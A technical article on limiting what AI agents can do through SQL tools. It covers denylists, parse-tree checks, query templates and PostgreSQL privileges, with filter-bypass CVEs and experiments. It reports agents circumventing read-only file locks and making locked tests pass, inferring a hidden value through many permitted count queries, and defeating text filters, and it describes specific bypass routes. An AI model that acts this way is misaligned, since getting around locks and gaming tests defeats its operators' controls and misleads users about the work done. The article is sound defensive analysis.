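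The agent read the error code and rewrote the query to include the condition from its objective, asking only for receipts of at least 1,000. FactGate accepted it. All nine runs reached the correct answer, in a median of five steps. The nine runs under row-level security were also all correct and had the same median, so the extra step that Wu attributes to the refusal is not visible in the medians. Under row-level security, the agent saw a median of 14 table cells. FactGate's records show a median of 6 released values.

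The refusal in effect corrected a careless query. The agent had requested more than it needed, and its next query requested what the task required. But the conditions were favourable, because a permitted query could complete the task, the error code indicated what kind of limit the agent had reached, and the objective already included the condition missing from the first query.

Nine runs are also too few to rule out other responses. If agents failed to recover this way in 28% of such runs, all nine runs would still succeed about one time in twenty. Wu, who developed FactGate, tested only one agent, one small table and one set of limits.

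### An objective that conflicted with the rule's purpose

The other objective was to find the department's largest single amount as precisely as possible, although an auditing rule allowed the agent only to count rows. Under row-level security, the agent repeatedly counted the receipts above a chosen amount and adjusted that amount after each answer. In 19 or 20 queries, it narrowed the largest amount to a range with a median width of 0.4, and in the best run it found the exact value.

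Each of these queries obeyed the auditing rule, so a text filter that accepted only counts would have accepted them all. The agent would have learned the figure from the series as a whole without being refused.

FactGate accepted six queries in each of its nine runs. The opening count used one unit of a limit of twelve, and each of the next five queries used two, which left too little for another query. Seven runs ended with a range 625 wide, about a third of the true amount of 1,910. The other two ended with much wider ranges because the agent had started its search too high.

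The agent stopped soon after the refusals began, even when told to be as precise as possible. FactGate refused 17 queries across the nine runs, or about two per run, and the median run ended at step 9 of a possible 20. In every run, the agent gave a range that contained the true amount.

This result is weak evidence of how the same agent would treat a denylist. FactGate recognises a repeated condition even if the agent writes it differently, and new conditions count toward the limit, so rephrasing gained nothing. A denylist may accept the next wording, which would give the agent a reason to keep trying.

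### When no permitted request completes the task

In a 2026 experiment with file permissions, agents could not get around a refusal by rewriting their request to comply with the rule. Researchers asked coding agents to fix bugs in FastAPI, a widely used Python framework for building web services, but made a file that the task depended on read-only. The agents weren't told about the lock and discovered it when they tried to edit the file. The right response was to report the locked file and leave it to the user.

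The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex. In five of the eight tasks, the locked file contained the bug. In the other three, the agent could fix the bug, but the locked file contained a test that required the faulty behaviour, so a correct fix would fail it. The researchers counted a run as a circumvention only if the agent worked around the lock and the test then passed.

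When the prompt was an ordinary bug report, the agents circumvented the lock very often. When the bug was in the locked file, Opus worked around the lock in 100% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 99% and Sonnet in 89%. When the test was locked instead, the rates were 40% for Opus, 66% for Sonnet and 94% for GPT-5.4. The researchers suggest that these rates were lower because an agent that had fixed the bug could report partial success, whereas one that couldn't reach the bug could report only failure.

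The operating system rejected every direct attempt by the agents to change the locked file. But the agents found other ways to change the program's behavior, which is what its users care about, or to make the test pass. An incomplete denylist likewise leaves agents other ways to produce the effect it is meant to block.

These rates come from a hard case, because the researchers chose tasks that no agent could finish while respecting the lock, and the user had explicitly asked for a fix. Most of the workarounds also corrected the bug, so an agent might appear to be serving the user well. A reporting agent that only needs to read data will rarely have to choose between finishing its task and respecting a lock, but an agent that has to correct an order's status through a read-only tool will face that choice every time.

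The rates also varied with the code. On each of four similar tasks in a second open-source project, the Claude models worked around the lock in 80% to 100% of runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 19 of 20 runs on one task and in none on the other three. A model's average rate can therefore be far from its rate on a particular task.

### What instructions change

The researchers repeated the FastAPI tasks with an extra instruction in the user's request. The table gives the share of runs with a circumvention when the bug was in the locked file.

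| Instruction added to the request | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 89% | 99% |
| Don't edit read-only files | 100% | 100% | 46% |
| Don't try to get access and create workarounds | 24% | 22% | 94% |
| Stop and report the problem | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The instruction not to edit read-only files made no useful difference to the Claude models' behavior. The agents often interpreted it as a ban only on editing the file directly, which left them free to get the same result by other means. They applied only the rule's wording, as a syntactic filter does. An agent that does this may describe its workaround as following the rule.

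The longer ban on workarounds helped the Claude models but not GPT-5.4, partly because of how the ban was worded. An agent could read it as forbidding only the combination of getting access and creating a workaround, an ambiguity the researchers acknowledge.

Asking the agent to stop and report was far more effective. The researchers tested two forms of this instruction, one of which also included the ban on workarounds. With either form, none of the 480 runs across eight tasks and three models ended in a circumvention. A likely reason is that an agent that reported the lock had now done what the user asked, whereas under the ordinary request it would have failed.

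Other changes in wording had effects that were hard to predict. When the user pasted the error message with a short request for a fix, GPT-5.4's rate fell from 99% to 10%, while the Claude models stayed above 90%. Each of these other prompts had only ten runs per task, so small differences between them mean little, but a fall this large is unlikely to be chance.

A developer can apply this result with almost no effort by adding to the agent's task an instruction to stop and report when a request is refused. The instruction doesn't make the filter stronger. It works only if the model follows it, and the experiment didn't test it against prompt injection.

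### Reports from AI and security companies

Companies that develop or secure agents have reported similar behaviour outside this experiment. OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use and has described them as sometimes "overly eager to work around restrictions" in pursuit of a user's goal. According to IT Brief UK, this was particularly likely when the wording of a request nudged the model towards it. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them during deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered a highest-severity alert. These counts can't be used to calculate *b* because they don't include how often an agent met a restriction and respected it.

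OpenAI also describes a long-running model that knowingly worked around a scanner, one of several incidents that led the company to pause the model's internal use. The incident shows that a model can do this without an outside attacker, but a single case is not enough to estimate how often it happens.

On 26 November 2026, the security laboratory Irregular published an experiment whose control was closer to a text filter. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ-агенту сказали «нельзя», а он услышал «ищи другой путь»*, a Russian news report, that in 107 of 120 runs, four models defeated a filter that searched for a text marker, despite its warning to stop.

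The conditions made this outcome more likely. The task came from a collection of cybersecurity tests, so the agents were expected to look for a way in. Two of the models, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also ran under programmes that give expanded access to their cyber capabilities, and they succeeded in all 60 of their runs. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 ran with standard settings and succeeded in 47 of 60. Expanded access therefore can't explain the whole result, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because the two groups consisted of different models.

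In a case report from Ona, which sells a competing control, Di Donato told a coding agent to find a way past a denylist. The agent did so, then proposed switching off a second control, which nobody had suggested. Getting past the denylist shows only that the agent could do so when told to. The proposal to switch off the second control is better evidence of persistence, but it comes from one session in which the user had already made clear that getting past the controls was welcome. The agent also asked for approval before running the command and explained its purpose, so an attentive user could have stopped it.

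### The case for refusing anyway

A denylist is still useful, mainly for stopping mistakes, which usually take the ordinary forms that denylists cover best. If the filter refuses a mistaken DELETE, the rows survive, and an agent that isn't set on deleting them has a chance to reconsider. For mistakes, *d* is high and *b* is low in the earlier formula, so even a list with many gaps prevents most of the harm.

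In FactGate's harmless task, for example, the agent's request for every row was excessive but not malicious, and a refusal was enough to correct it. The file permissions also stopped the most direct edits every time, so an agent that carelessly attempted one and had no further need to change the file would have done no damage.

A refusal does not always correct the mistake behind a query, however, so how well a filter protects the data can depend on the message it returns. Suppose an agent connected to a live database believes it is using a test database and tries to empty a table. If the tool replies only that the query contains a forbidden word, the agent still believes that emptying the table is safe and may look for another way to do it. A reply that identifies the database as live would correct the mistake.

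More informative messages can also show an agent how a control works. Antipov reports that Irregular's researchers recommend keeping detailed diagnostic messages and records of triggered controls confidential for this reason. A developer can greatly reduce this risk by describing what the tool permits without identifying the pattern that matched. For example, the message could say that the tool only reads data and that the agent should report any change it needs to the user.

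An error message that tells the agent to stop may not be enough by itself. In the file experiment, the user gave the instruction to stop as part of the task, and it worked every time. In Irregular's experiment, the control gave the instruction after the agent had already begun, and it usually failed. The experiments also differed in their models, tasks and safeguards, so they don't prove that the source of the instruction made the difference. They do give developers a reason to put the instruction in the task as well as in the error message.

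Refusals can also alert a person to a problem, but simply counting them is a poor way to detect one. FactGate issued 11 refusals in the nine runs with the harmless objective and 17 in the nine runs with the other objective. Suspending the agent at its second refusal would have interrupted at least one harmless run. It would also have come too late to prevent much of the disclosure in the other runs, because the agent had already received six answers before its first refusal.

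A stricter filter will also refuse more legitimate work. FactGate accepts only a restricted part of SQL, which works like an allowlist. Wu had a Claude model write one query for each of 40 ordinary reporting questions, and FactGate accepted 22 of the queries (55%). Most of the other 18 used features that FactGate doesn't support, such as certain date functions and comparisons between columns.

Correcting the model's instructions, which had wrongly listed three unsupported features as permitted, reduced these refusals only slightly. Wu repeated the test three times with each version of the instructions. FactGate accepted 67 of 120 queries with the corrected version and 58 of 120 with the original. For the seven questions whose earlier queries had failed on those features, it accepted none of the 42 queries across both versions. With the corrected instructions, the model avoided the three features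 more often but used something else that FactGate refused.

Wu didn't let the model revise these queries, so the test doesn't show how many questions it could have answered after a refusal. The harmless task suggests that an agent can recover when an acceptable query is easy to find. If no query the filter permits can answer the question, the agent has to give up or look for a way around the filter, and a user who needs the answer may encourage it to keep trying.

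## Grammar-aware parsing: what it repairs and what it leaves

Several newer database tools for agents check a query's syntax tree instead of its characters. This check stops an agent that keeps trying only if the tool parses queries the same way the database does and its rules cover everything that can appear in the tree.

### From text to tree and back

Take the reporting agent's harmless query about late orders:

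`SELECT count(*) FROM orders WHERE shipped_on > promised_on;`

A careful check handles it in six steps:

1. Parse the text with the grammar of the database that will run it, and refuse it if parsing fails.
2. Count the statements, and refuse the request unless there is exactly one.
3. Visit every node of the tree and compare its type with a list of permitted types.
4. Where a node names a function, an operator or a table, look that name up in a list of permitted names.
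5. Refuse the query if any node type or name is missing from the lists.
6. Write a new query from the tree and send that to the database in place of the agent's text.

The first step produces a tree like this one, shown here with simplified labels:

```
SELECT statement
├─ values to return
│  └─ function call: count (all rows)
├─ source
│  └─ table name: orders
└─ condition
   └─ operator: >
      ├─ column name: shipped_on
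      └─ column name: promised_on
```

The spaces and the semicolon are gone. The check compares a handful of nodes with its lists and looks up three names: `count`, `orders` and the operator. It looks up the operator because PostgreSQL lets users define new operators, each of which runs a function.

A filter that regenerates the query in the last step can change it as well as check it. According to Glama's directory entry *pgwarden-mcp*, this open-source PostgreSQL server adds a default limit of 500 rows to any agent query without one and lowers any limit above 5,000.

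Regeneration can also protect against parsing errors. If the filter misparses the agent's text, the database receives a query built from the filter's parse, so the agent may get a wrong answer, but the database runs only what the filter checked. This works only if the printing code builds every part of the query from the tree and follows the database's own quoting rules. A library that merely rejoins the original pieces of text sends the database the same text that the filter misparsed.

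The code that turns a parsed query back into SQL text has errors of its own. An, Mahathevan and Rigger describe one in SQLFlex, a parser they built (*Dialect-Agnostic SQL Parsing via LLM-Based Segmentation*, 2026). CockroachDB lets a query name an index after a table, and SQLFlex sometimes read the index name as part of the table name, so the regenerated query referred to a different table.

### Failures that parsing removes

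Parsing handles most of the published spelling tricks. A parser that follows MySQL's rules treats a comment between two words as whitespace, and PostgreSQL's parser gives a function the same name in the parse tree with or without quotation marks. Comments and quoted names like those that got past AWS's filters therefore don't change the tree. Parsing also removes the false alarms over harmless words in quoted values.

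A parser also counts statements reliably, unlike a filter that counts semicolons, but the developer still has to write the rule that allows only one. The developers of pgwarden-mcp call the lack of this rule the most serious hole they found in their tool. It parsed each request, then calculated a row limit and a plan for masking private data as if the request contained one statement. The database driver ran every statement and returned only the last one's rows, which neither protection covered. The server now refuses agent requests with more than one statement.

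Langroid, a framework for building applications on language models, parsed each query to confirm that it was a SELECT, but looked for dangerous functions by searching the raw text. OSV's *CVE-2026-54760* (2026) explains that the search missed calls written in other forms that PostgreSQL accepts. The developers had assumed that a function's name always appears in one form. They had added the search pattern to repair an earlier flaw, in which the list of dangerous functions lacked a file-reading function. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2577* attributes the missed calls to matching text instead of taking function names from the parse tree. Version 0.65.1 fixed this flaw.

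### What the tree does not show

A parse tree contains the names of the functions a query calls, but not their code. A filter's author can study PostgreSQL's built-in functions in the manual and permit the harmless ones, but needs to read the code of any function an administrator has added. If the author can't determine everything a function might run, as can happen with dynamic SQL, the safe choice is not to permit the function.

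Tables raise a similar problem, because the node labelled `orders` may refer to a view that calls functions of its own. The filter in pgwarden-mcp can't read the database's catalog, so it checks only names. One of pgwarden-mcp's health checks needs to read sequences, the counters PostgreSQL uses to number new rows, so the filter permits a sequence if its name follows PostgreSQL's usual pattern for a permitted table. Its developers warn that this also makes an ordinary table readable if its name fits the pattern.

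A filter with access to the catalog could look up what each name refers to, but the answer can change in the time before the query runs, usually a fraction of a second. Much more time passes between someone approving a function for the list and an agent calling it, and an administrator may have rewritten the function in the meantime.

Some disclosure rules depend on who is asking, which the parse tree doesn't show either. Suppose several shops keep their sales in one `orders` table, and each shop's agent should see only its own shop's rows. With pgwarden-mcp, an administrator can require every query on the table to specify a shop number. An agent that forgets the condition then can't read every shop's orders. But the rule checks only that the condition is there, so an agent working for shop 42 can still request shop 99's rows. The developers call the rule a guardrail and warn against treating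 it as isolation between customers.

A complete rule can take a lot of work to write. The same tool can mask a column of email addresses so that the agent receives only part of each one. Masking happens after the database has run the query, so an agent could otherwise learn a real address by using it in a condition and seeing which rows come back. The developers therefore had to find every place in a query where a masked column can affect the result, including joins, sorting, grouping and conditions inside totals. The one remaining leak they acknowledge is that an agent can still learn how many different values the column contains.

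These rules also block ordinary queries. If a table has hidden columns, pgwarden-mcp rejects a request for "all columns" because it has no list of the table's columns. It rejects some joins for the same reason. Its error messages explain how to rewrite each query, which should help an agent that is willing to follow the rule.

### The choice of parser

The safest parser for a filter is the database's own. The Python library pglast packages PostgreSQL's parser, and Microsoft publishes one for T-SQL, the dialect of its SQL Server database. Many other databases keep their parser inside the engine, and extracting it would take significant effort, according to An and colleagues. Developers who support several databases often prefer a general parser. One of the best known, SQLGlot, covers more than 30 dialects with over 20,000 lines of parsing code.

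The SQL dialects a parser has to cover differ widely. *Understanding and Reusing Test Suites Across Database Systems* (2024) ran test queries written for several databases on the other databases and identified 18 kinds of incompatibility in SQLite, 53 in PostgreSQL and 59 in DuckDB. Some dialects differ in meaning as well as grammar. *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (2026) notes that the SQL standard leaves many behaviours to each database's developers, and that databases convert values between types inconsistently. Two databases can therefore accept the same text, parse it into similar trees and return different results.

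An and colleagues measured how much general parsers differ from PostgreSQL's own. They took SELECT statements from PostgreSQL's test suite and checked whether each parser could turn a query into a tree, print the tree as text, and repeat both steps without the text changing. They also compared the names and operators in each tree with those pglast found.

| Parser | Stable text | Matching table names | Matching column names | Matching operators |
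|---|---|---|---|---|
| pglast (PostgreSQL's own) | 100% | reference | reference | reference |
| SQLGlot, PostgreSQL mode | 87.99% | 79.37% | 88.40% | 86.58% |
| SQLGlot, general mode | 86.67% | 77.46% | 86.58% | 84.76% |
| SQLFlex | 96.88% | 94.86% | 98.09% | 97.68% |

pglast got a perfect score partly because the researchers had already removed queries that a PostgreSQL parser couldn't read. Almost all of SQLGlot's failures in the first column were queries it could not parse. A filter would refuse these, which would reduce usefulness but not safety.

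The mismatched table names are more worrying. Comparing SQLGlot's first two figures in PostgreSQL mode shows that at least 8.6% of the queries kept stable text but produced table names that did not match. The researchers don't explain these cases, and some may come from differences in how the two parsers represent the same query. Still, a filter that restricts an agent to certain tables relies on these names, and testing whether the text stays stable would not reveal the mismatch.

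These rates probably overstate the disagreement on everyday queries, because a test suite exercises unusual features. An and colleagues cite a finding that about 70% of the queries in PostgreSQL's suite don't work on other databases. But they also found disagreement when they tested 18,139 CREATE TABLE statements from a collection of database schemas. SQLGlot's PostgreSQL mode got every element they checked right in 80.69% of those statements.

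SQLFlex did better by using a language model, GPT-4.1, to divide up any query that its grammar couldn't parse. This tolerance is useful in a program that tidies SQL but risky in a filter, where unfamiliar syntax is a reason to refuse a query. An and colleagues describe the method as best-effort and leave uses that depend on correctness to future work. In one case, SQLFlex mistook a type conversion for a column name, but the first test missed the error because the printed text still matched the original.

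#### A misreading in pgAdmin

A general parser can misread a query instead of rejecting it, as happened in pgAdmin's AI assistant. The developers had repaired the assistant's read-only mode by requiring exactly one statement with a permitted first word. They counted the statements with sqlparse, a general SQL library for Python. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-17351 pgadmin4* (2026), sqlparse and PostgreSQL had different rules for where some quoted values end. sqlparse could therefore count a request as one SELECT when PostgreSQL would run it as several statements, including one that ended the read-only transaction.

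pgAdmin's first repair also failed. It set the database driver to use a prepared statement, which can hold only one statement, but the driver ignored this under pgAdmin's default settings. The final repair changes the setting on the assistant's own connection, so PostgreSQL itself rejects the extra statements. Red Hat reports that a test against a live PostgreSQL 18 database confirmed this. PostgreSQL's *pgAdmin 4 v9.17 Released* lists the repair and describes the earlier one as incomplete.

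The developers' repair is more reliable for this purpose than replacing sqlparse with PostgreSQL's parser would have been, because the program that runs the query also does the count, with the same version and settings.

#### A tool built on Microsoft's parser

SqlAugur, an MCP server for SQL Server, parses requests with Microsoft's T-SQL parser. According to its page in the NuGet package registry, *SqlAugur 1.6.1*, a request must contain one SELECT statement. It may not create a table from the results, read from linked servers, override the recursion limit or use any of several named features that fetch outside data.

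The last rule is a small denylist within an allowlist of statement types. If Microsoft adds another feature that fetches outside data, SqlAugur's developer will have to notice it and update the rule. SqlAugur also permits queries across all the databases on a server and relies on the login's permissions to restrict them.

The developer claims that comments, quoted text and encoding tricks can't defeat the check. This is plausible, since the parser comes from the database's vendor, but the page gives no results from outside testers. It shows 126 downloads of the July 2026 version, so few people may have tried to defeat the check.

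### The flaw in Postgres MCP Pro

Postgres MCP Pro, Crystal DBA's PostgreSQL server for agents, used most of the protections described above. Its README, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, recommends a restricted mode for production databases exposed to untrusted users. It calls a database account with read-only permissions "a good approach" but adds that many people find this cumbersome. The developers instead ran each query in a read-only transaction. They parsed the query with pglast beforehand, mainly to stop an agent from ending the transaction.

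The check had a list of permitted node types and a list of permitted functions. In June 2026, George Chen found that it didn't apply the function list everywhere. PostgreSQL lets a function supply rows where a query normally names a table, and the parser wraps such a function in a different type of node. The check permitted that node type but never compared the name of the function inside it with the function list.

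In a report on GitHub, Chen describes a test of version 0.3.0 with PostgreSQL 16. The server refused to create a table or to run a file-reading function in its usual position. But it accepted the same function where a table name would normally go, and returned the contents of a file from the database's host. The read-only transaction did not prevent this, because reading a file changes no data.

An agent could find this bypass without trying to defeat the filter. Programmers normally put functions that return many rows in the table position, so a model whose first call was refused might well try the function there next.

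Chen's test could read the file because it connected as a superuser. An account without superuser rights or PostgreSQL's privilege to read server files could not have done so. Chen recommends using such an account and checking function names in both positions.

Chen published the report openly after an email to the company bounced and the project turned out to have no private channel for security reports. OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) dates the official entry to 4 September and lists every version up to 0.3.0 as affected. VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* rates the flaw's severity at 9.2 out of 10. On 5 September, a proposed fix was awaiting review. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) still listed no fixed version on 3 December, but it had no reports of attacks.

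#### Two readings of the flaw

Callahan (2026), in *Postgres MCP Pro Restricted-Mode Bypass Exposes the Gap in AI Database Security*, treats the flaw as evidence that a check outside the database can't replace the database's own permissions, because a single gap is enough to defeat it. The case is stronger evidence for this than a failed word list would be, because the server disclosed files even though Crystal DBA's developers had used PostgreSQL's own grammar, permitted only listed forms and added a read-only transaction.

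The other reading is that the parser worked and the rule was incomplete. PostgreSQL's grammar identified the function correctly, and the check could have found its name in the parse tree. Chen's proposed repair keeps the parser and the lists and only applies the function list in one more place. In terms of the soundness conditions, the developers had permitted a form without examining everything it could contain.

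The second reading describes the cause better. The flaw weakens the case for relying on a tree check alone, because SQL has many kinds of node, some of which contain others, and a parser doesn't warn developers when they forget to write a rule for one of them. The flaw is not evidence that PostgreSQL's parser misreads queries, and a keyword filter would not have been safer.

Developers can make such omissions less likely. A check could collect function names from the whole tree before applying any rules, so that a function's position no longer matters. An automated test in pgwarden-mcp finds every place where the program runs a query and fails if nobody has classified that place as running the agent's SQL or the server's own. A similar test could list every node type in the parser's grammar and fail if any permitted type has no rule for its contents.

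Even so, such tests can't find a mistake in a rule that exists. According to the pgwarden-mcp documentation, bugs in its filter cause refusals, because the filter rejects whatever it can't resolve. That is true when the filter fails to recognise a name, but it wasn't true of the missing one-statement rule or of the function check in Postgres MCP Pro. In both cases, the filter found nothing wrong and accepted the query.

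### Fixed query templates

A developer can avoid most of these problems by not accepting SQL from the agent at all. The developer writes each query in advance, and the agent picks one by name and fills in its values. A template for late orders might be:

`SELECT count(*) FROM orders WHERE shipped_on > promised_on AND region = ?;`

The agent has a tool that takes a region and returns a number. If it tries to change an order's status, it has no query text to rephrase, and passing different regions won't help. The author can examine one query closely instead of a large part of SQL, but must examine any stored code behind it just as closely.

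A filter that approves stored procedures by name also needs to check their parameters. SqlAugur lets agents run up to 16 diagnostic stored procedures, but some of these can write their results to a table if the caller sets certain parameters. The developer blocks those parameters so that an agent can't use an approved procedure to change data.

Templates have advantages besides security. Six of the nine tools in Postgres MCP Pro take no SQL from the agent. Its developers prefer fixed health checks because these give repeatable results, whereas a model may write a different query each time.

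The agent can answer only the questions the developer foresaw, but a flexible template can cover many of them. If managers want any of five totals, grouped by any of six columns, for any of four periods, one template with three lists of choices covers all 120 combinations. A question that compares two periods, or also uses a table of deliveries, needs another template.

Each new template also takes up space in the model's context, because the model has to read a description of every tool it can use. To save space, SqlAugur, which has up to 31 tools, can show the agent only six core tools at first and load the rest on request. This depends on the client program, and the developer warns that Claude Code doesn't display tools loaded this way.

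None of these projects measures how many real questions its fixed tools can answer. The FactGate test gives a rough idea of how limiting fixed tools are likely to be, since even a restricted form of SQL accepted only 55% of a model's first queries for ordinary reporting questions. Templates allow a narrower range of queries than that, although their author can choose them to fit the most common questions.

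SqlAugur and Postgres MCP Pro both offer a tool for free-form SQL alongside their fixed tools. This makes them more useful, but an agent that fails to get an effect through a template can then try free-form SQL. The templates protect the data only if the developer removes the free-form tool or restricts it separately. A reporting agent that answers the same few dozen questions every week may lose little without that tool, and the developer could record the questions that no template could answer to see which templates to add.

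## Database privileges: what they enforce and where they fall short

A developer who must keep a free-form SQL tool can still protect the data by restricting the tool's database account. The database's privilege check doesn't depend on a query's wording, so rewording a query doesn't get an agent past it. If the account lacks the DELETE privilege on `orders`, a DELETE on that table fails whether the agent sends it on its own or inside a larger statement. But the database enforces only the privileges someone has configured, and it can't control which other accounts the agent can reach.

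### A role for the reporting agent

For read-only use, AWS recommends a role that can connect to the database, use the schemas the agent needs (a schema is a named group of tables) and read from them. It also recommends making the role's transactions read-only. If `orders` is in a schema named `sales`, in a database named `shop`, an administrator could write:

```
CREATE ROLE reporter LOGIN;
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE shop TO reporter;
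GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA sales TO reporter;
GRANT SELECT ON sales.orders TO reporter;
ALTER ROLE reporter SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
```

The administrator also has to give the role a password or another way to log in. This version is slightly narrower than AWS's because it lets the agent read only one table, not the whole schema. If an agent has to change data, AWS recommends granting only the INSERT, UPDATE or DELETE privileges it needs, on the tables where it needs them.

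Privileges work like an allowlist, since a role can do to a table only what someone has granted. The `reporter` role can't empty or drop `orders`, although no line above mentions either action. Whoever sets the privileges therefore doesn't have to anticipate every statement that removes rows.

However, the five lines may not show everything the role can do. PostgreSQL's *GRANT* explains that a role has the sum of the privileges granted to it directly, those of any role it belongs to, and those granted to PUBLIC, a group that includes every role. Revoking a privilege from `reporter` therefore changes nothing if PUBLIC still has it. By default, PUBLIC can connect to any new database, so the second line matters only if an administrator has removed that default.

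### Restricting columns and rows

An administrator can also grant access to individual columns. This line would replace the fourth one above:

`GRANT SELECT (order_id, region, status, shipped_on, promised_on) ON sales.orders TO reporter;`

A column-level grant would still let the agent count late orders but not read the delivery notes, where a customer might have hidden instructions. It has to replace the table-wide grant, because a role that can read the whole table can read every column.

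PostgreSQL requires a privilege on every column a query uses, including columns that appear only in a condition or a sort order. An agent without that privilege therefore can't work out a hidden value by filtering on its column. To protect their masked columns, pgwarden-mcp's developers had to find every place a query can use a column themselves.

In an example from PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, a user named Alice requests all columns of a table when she may read only some, and the database returns a "permission denied" error that names the table. Her request succeeds when it lists only the permitted columns. The error doesn't identify the column that caused the refusal, so a developer should list the permitted columns in the tool's description. Otherwise, an agent with a legitimate question may conclude that it can't read the table at all.

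Row-level security restricts rows. Suppose several shops share the `orders` table and shop 42's agent logs in as `reporter_42`, a role with its own grants. The table's owner could write:

```
ALTER TABLE sales.orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY shop_42_reads ON sales.orders
  FOR SELECT TO reporter_42 USING (shop_id = 42);
```

PostgreSQL tests this condition on each row before it applies the query's own conditions, except that it may first run functions known not to leak information about their inputs. If the agent asks for shop 99's orders, it gets an empty result. The same request would succeed under pgwarden-mcp's rule, which only requires a query to specify some shop number.

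If a query returns an empty result instead of an error, the agent receives no refusal that might prompt it to look for another way to get the data, but it may wrongly tell a manager that shop 99 has no orders. The tool's description should therefore say that the agent sees only one shop.

Switching on row-level security affects every role that uses the table. A role without a policy sees no rows, so the owner of `orders` would also need to write policies for the shops' websites. A row is visible if any one ordinary policy permits it, so a broad policy added later can undo a narrow one. PostgreSQL also has restrictive policies, which a row must satisfy in addition to the ordinary ones.

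The policies don't apply to superusers, roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute, or the table's owner, unless the owner has chosen to be subject to them. They also don't apply to TRUNCATE, which empties a whole table, so a role with that privilege could delete every shop's orders. Checks that a value is unique are exempt too, so an agent allowed to insert orders could learn from a duplicate-number error that another shop already has an order with that number.

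The policy above depends on the role that logged in. Developers sometimes use a single role for all shops and write a policy that reads the shop's number from a session setting. That design suits a website whose code writes every query, but it is unsafe for an agent that writes its own SQL, because any session can change such a setting.

MySQL has privileges on tables and columns but no built-in row-level security. Its administrators usually restrict rows with views.

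### Views and functions that use their owner's rights

A role can legitimately use a view to read data from a table it has no right to read directly. PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges* gives the example of someone who keeps a list of phone numbers, some of them private, and creates a view that leaves the private ones blank. The owner gives an office assistant the right to read the view but not the table. When the assistant queries the view, PostgreSQL checks the assistant's right to the view and the view owner's right to the table.

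An administrator could create a view of daily totals by region and grant the reporting agent access only to that view. The agent could then answer many of the managers' questions, but it could not read individual orders, however it worded its queries.

Because PostgreSQL uses the view owner's rights, a view can also accidentally bypass row-level security. If the owner of `orders` creates a view of all its columns and lets `reporter_42` read it, the agent sees every shop's rows, since the policies don't apply to the table's owner. Crunchy Data's *CREATE VIEW*, another copied chapter of the PostgreSQL manual, describes a view option, `security_invoker`, that fixes this by making PostgreSQL check the querying role's permissions. PostgreSQL then also applies that role's row policies, according to Rasheed's *pgsql*, the note that accompanied the change to PostgreSQL's code. The developers chose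 the option's name to match MySQL's equivalent, according to their discussion in *[PATCH] Add reloption for views to enable RLS*.

Views that hide rows have another weakness. To save time, PostgreSQL may run a function from the user's query before it applies the view's condition, so the function can reveal rows that the view was supposed to hide. The `security_barrier` option makes PostgreSQL apply the view's condition first, but queries on the view may become much slower. Even then, a user may learn something about the hidden rows from how long queries take or from the plans the database chooses. PostgreSQL's advice is that anyone concerned about such leaks should probably not grant any access to the data.

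Functions marked SECURITY DEFINER also run with their owner's rights, as CYBERTEC's *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL* (2019) explains. Other functions run with their caller's rights, so one that deletes orders fails when `reporter` calls it.

Suppose an administrator has written a marked function that deletes last year's orders, so that a nightly job with few privileges can call it. PostgreSQL lets every role run a new function by default, so the reporting agent could call it from a SELECT and delete the rows, even though `reporter` has no DELETE privilege. The role's read-only setting would prevent this only while it stayed on. The administrator wrongly assumes that a role's own grants show everything it can cause. The administrator can fix this by revoking PUBLIC's right to run the function and granting it only to the nightly job.

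A function that the agent is allowed to run can still be unsafe if it refers to tables without naming their schemas. PostgreSQL then searches a list of schemas for each name. If an untrusted user can create objects in one of those schemas, they can put their own table or function where the original function will find it. PostgreSQL's documentation, as CYBERTEC quotes it, advises function authors to exclude such schemas from the list.

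By default, a MySQL account needs a grant before it can run a stored procedure, but the procedure then runs with its creator's rights unless the creator chose otherwise. An administrator who lets an agent's account run a procedure therefore has to check what the procedure's creator is allowed to do.

Owner's rights are also useful for making a write privilege much narrower. An administrator could write a function that cancels one order if the order hasn't shipped, mark it SECURITY DEFINER and let the agent run it. The agent could then cancel unshipped orders without any UPDATE privilege on the table.

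### Settings that a session can change

AWS's bulletin tells administrators to "force" read-only transactions at the role level, but the last line of its example only sets a default. PostgreSQL's documentation page *SET TRANSACTION* states that a session can override this default for any transaction. *All Your GUCs in a Row*, a series of articles about PostgreSQL's settings, calls the default "a guardrail, not a sandbox".

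| Control | Can the agent's own session change it? |
|---|---|
| Grants on tables and columns | No |
| Row-level security policies | No |
| Limit on disk space for temporary files | No, unless someone has given the role that right |
| Read-only default for transactions | Yes |
| Time limit for each statement | Yes |
| Read-only state of a standby server | No |

Turning off the read-only default would not let an agent write to `orders`, because `reporter` has no write privilege there. The default is useful as a second layer because it stops accidental writes if someone later grants the role too many privileges, or if the agent calls a function that runs with its owner's privileges.

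A read-only transaction also permits some writes. It blocks INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE on ordinary tables, along with every CREATE, ALTER and DROP, but allows writes to temporary tables. According to PostgreSQL's manual, it "does not prevent all writes to disk". Until recently, a read-only transaction could also change rows on another server through a PostgreSQL extension that makes that server's tables appear local. According to PostgreSQL's release notes (2026), version 19, released on 19 November 2026, prevents this.

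A standby server gives a firmer guarantee. It keeps a copy of the database by continuously applying changes from the primary server, and it runs every transaction as read-only regardless of the settings. Even a superuser's DELETE fails there. The company has to pay for a second server, and the copy may be slightly out of date. The standby also doesn't prevent disclosure, because it contains the same rows and a superuser could still read files on its host.

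### Sessions that several users share

One user's change to a database session's settings can affect other users. Anthropic's reference server reused its pooled connections for later tool calls. Datadog Security Labs also showed that one call to this server could end the read-only transaction and then set the session's query time limit to one millisecond. The database would then cancel any later query on that connection that took longer, whoever sent it.

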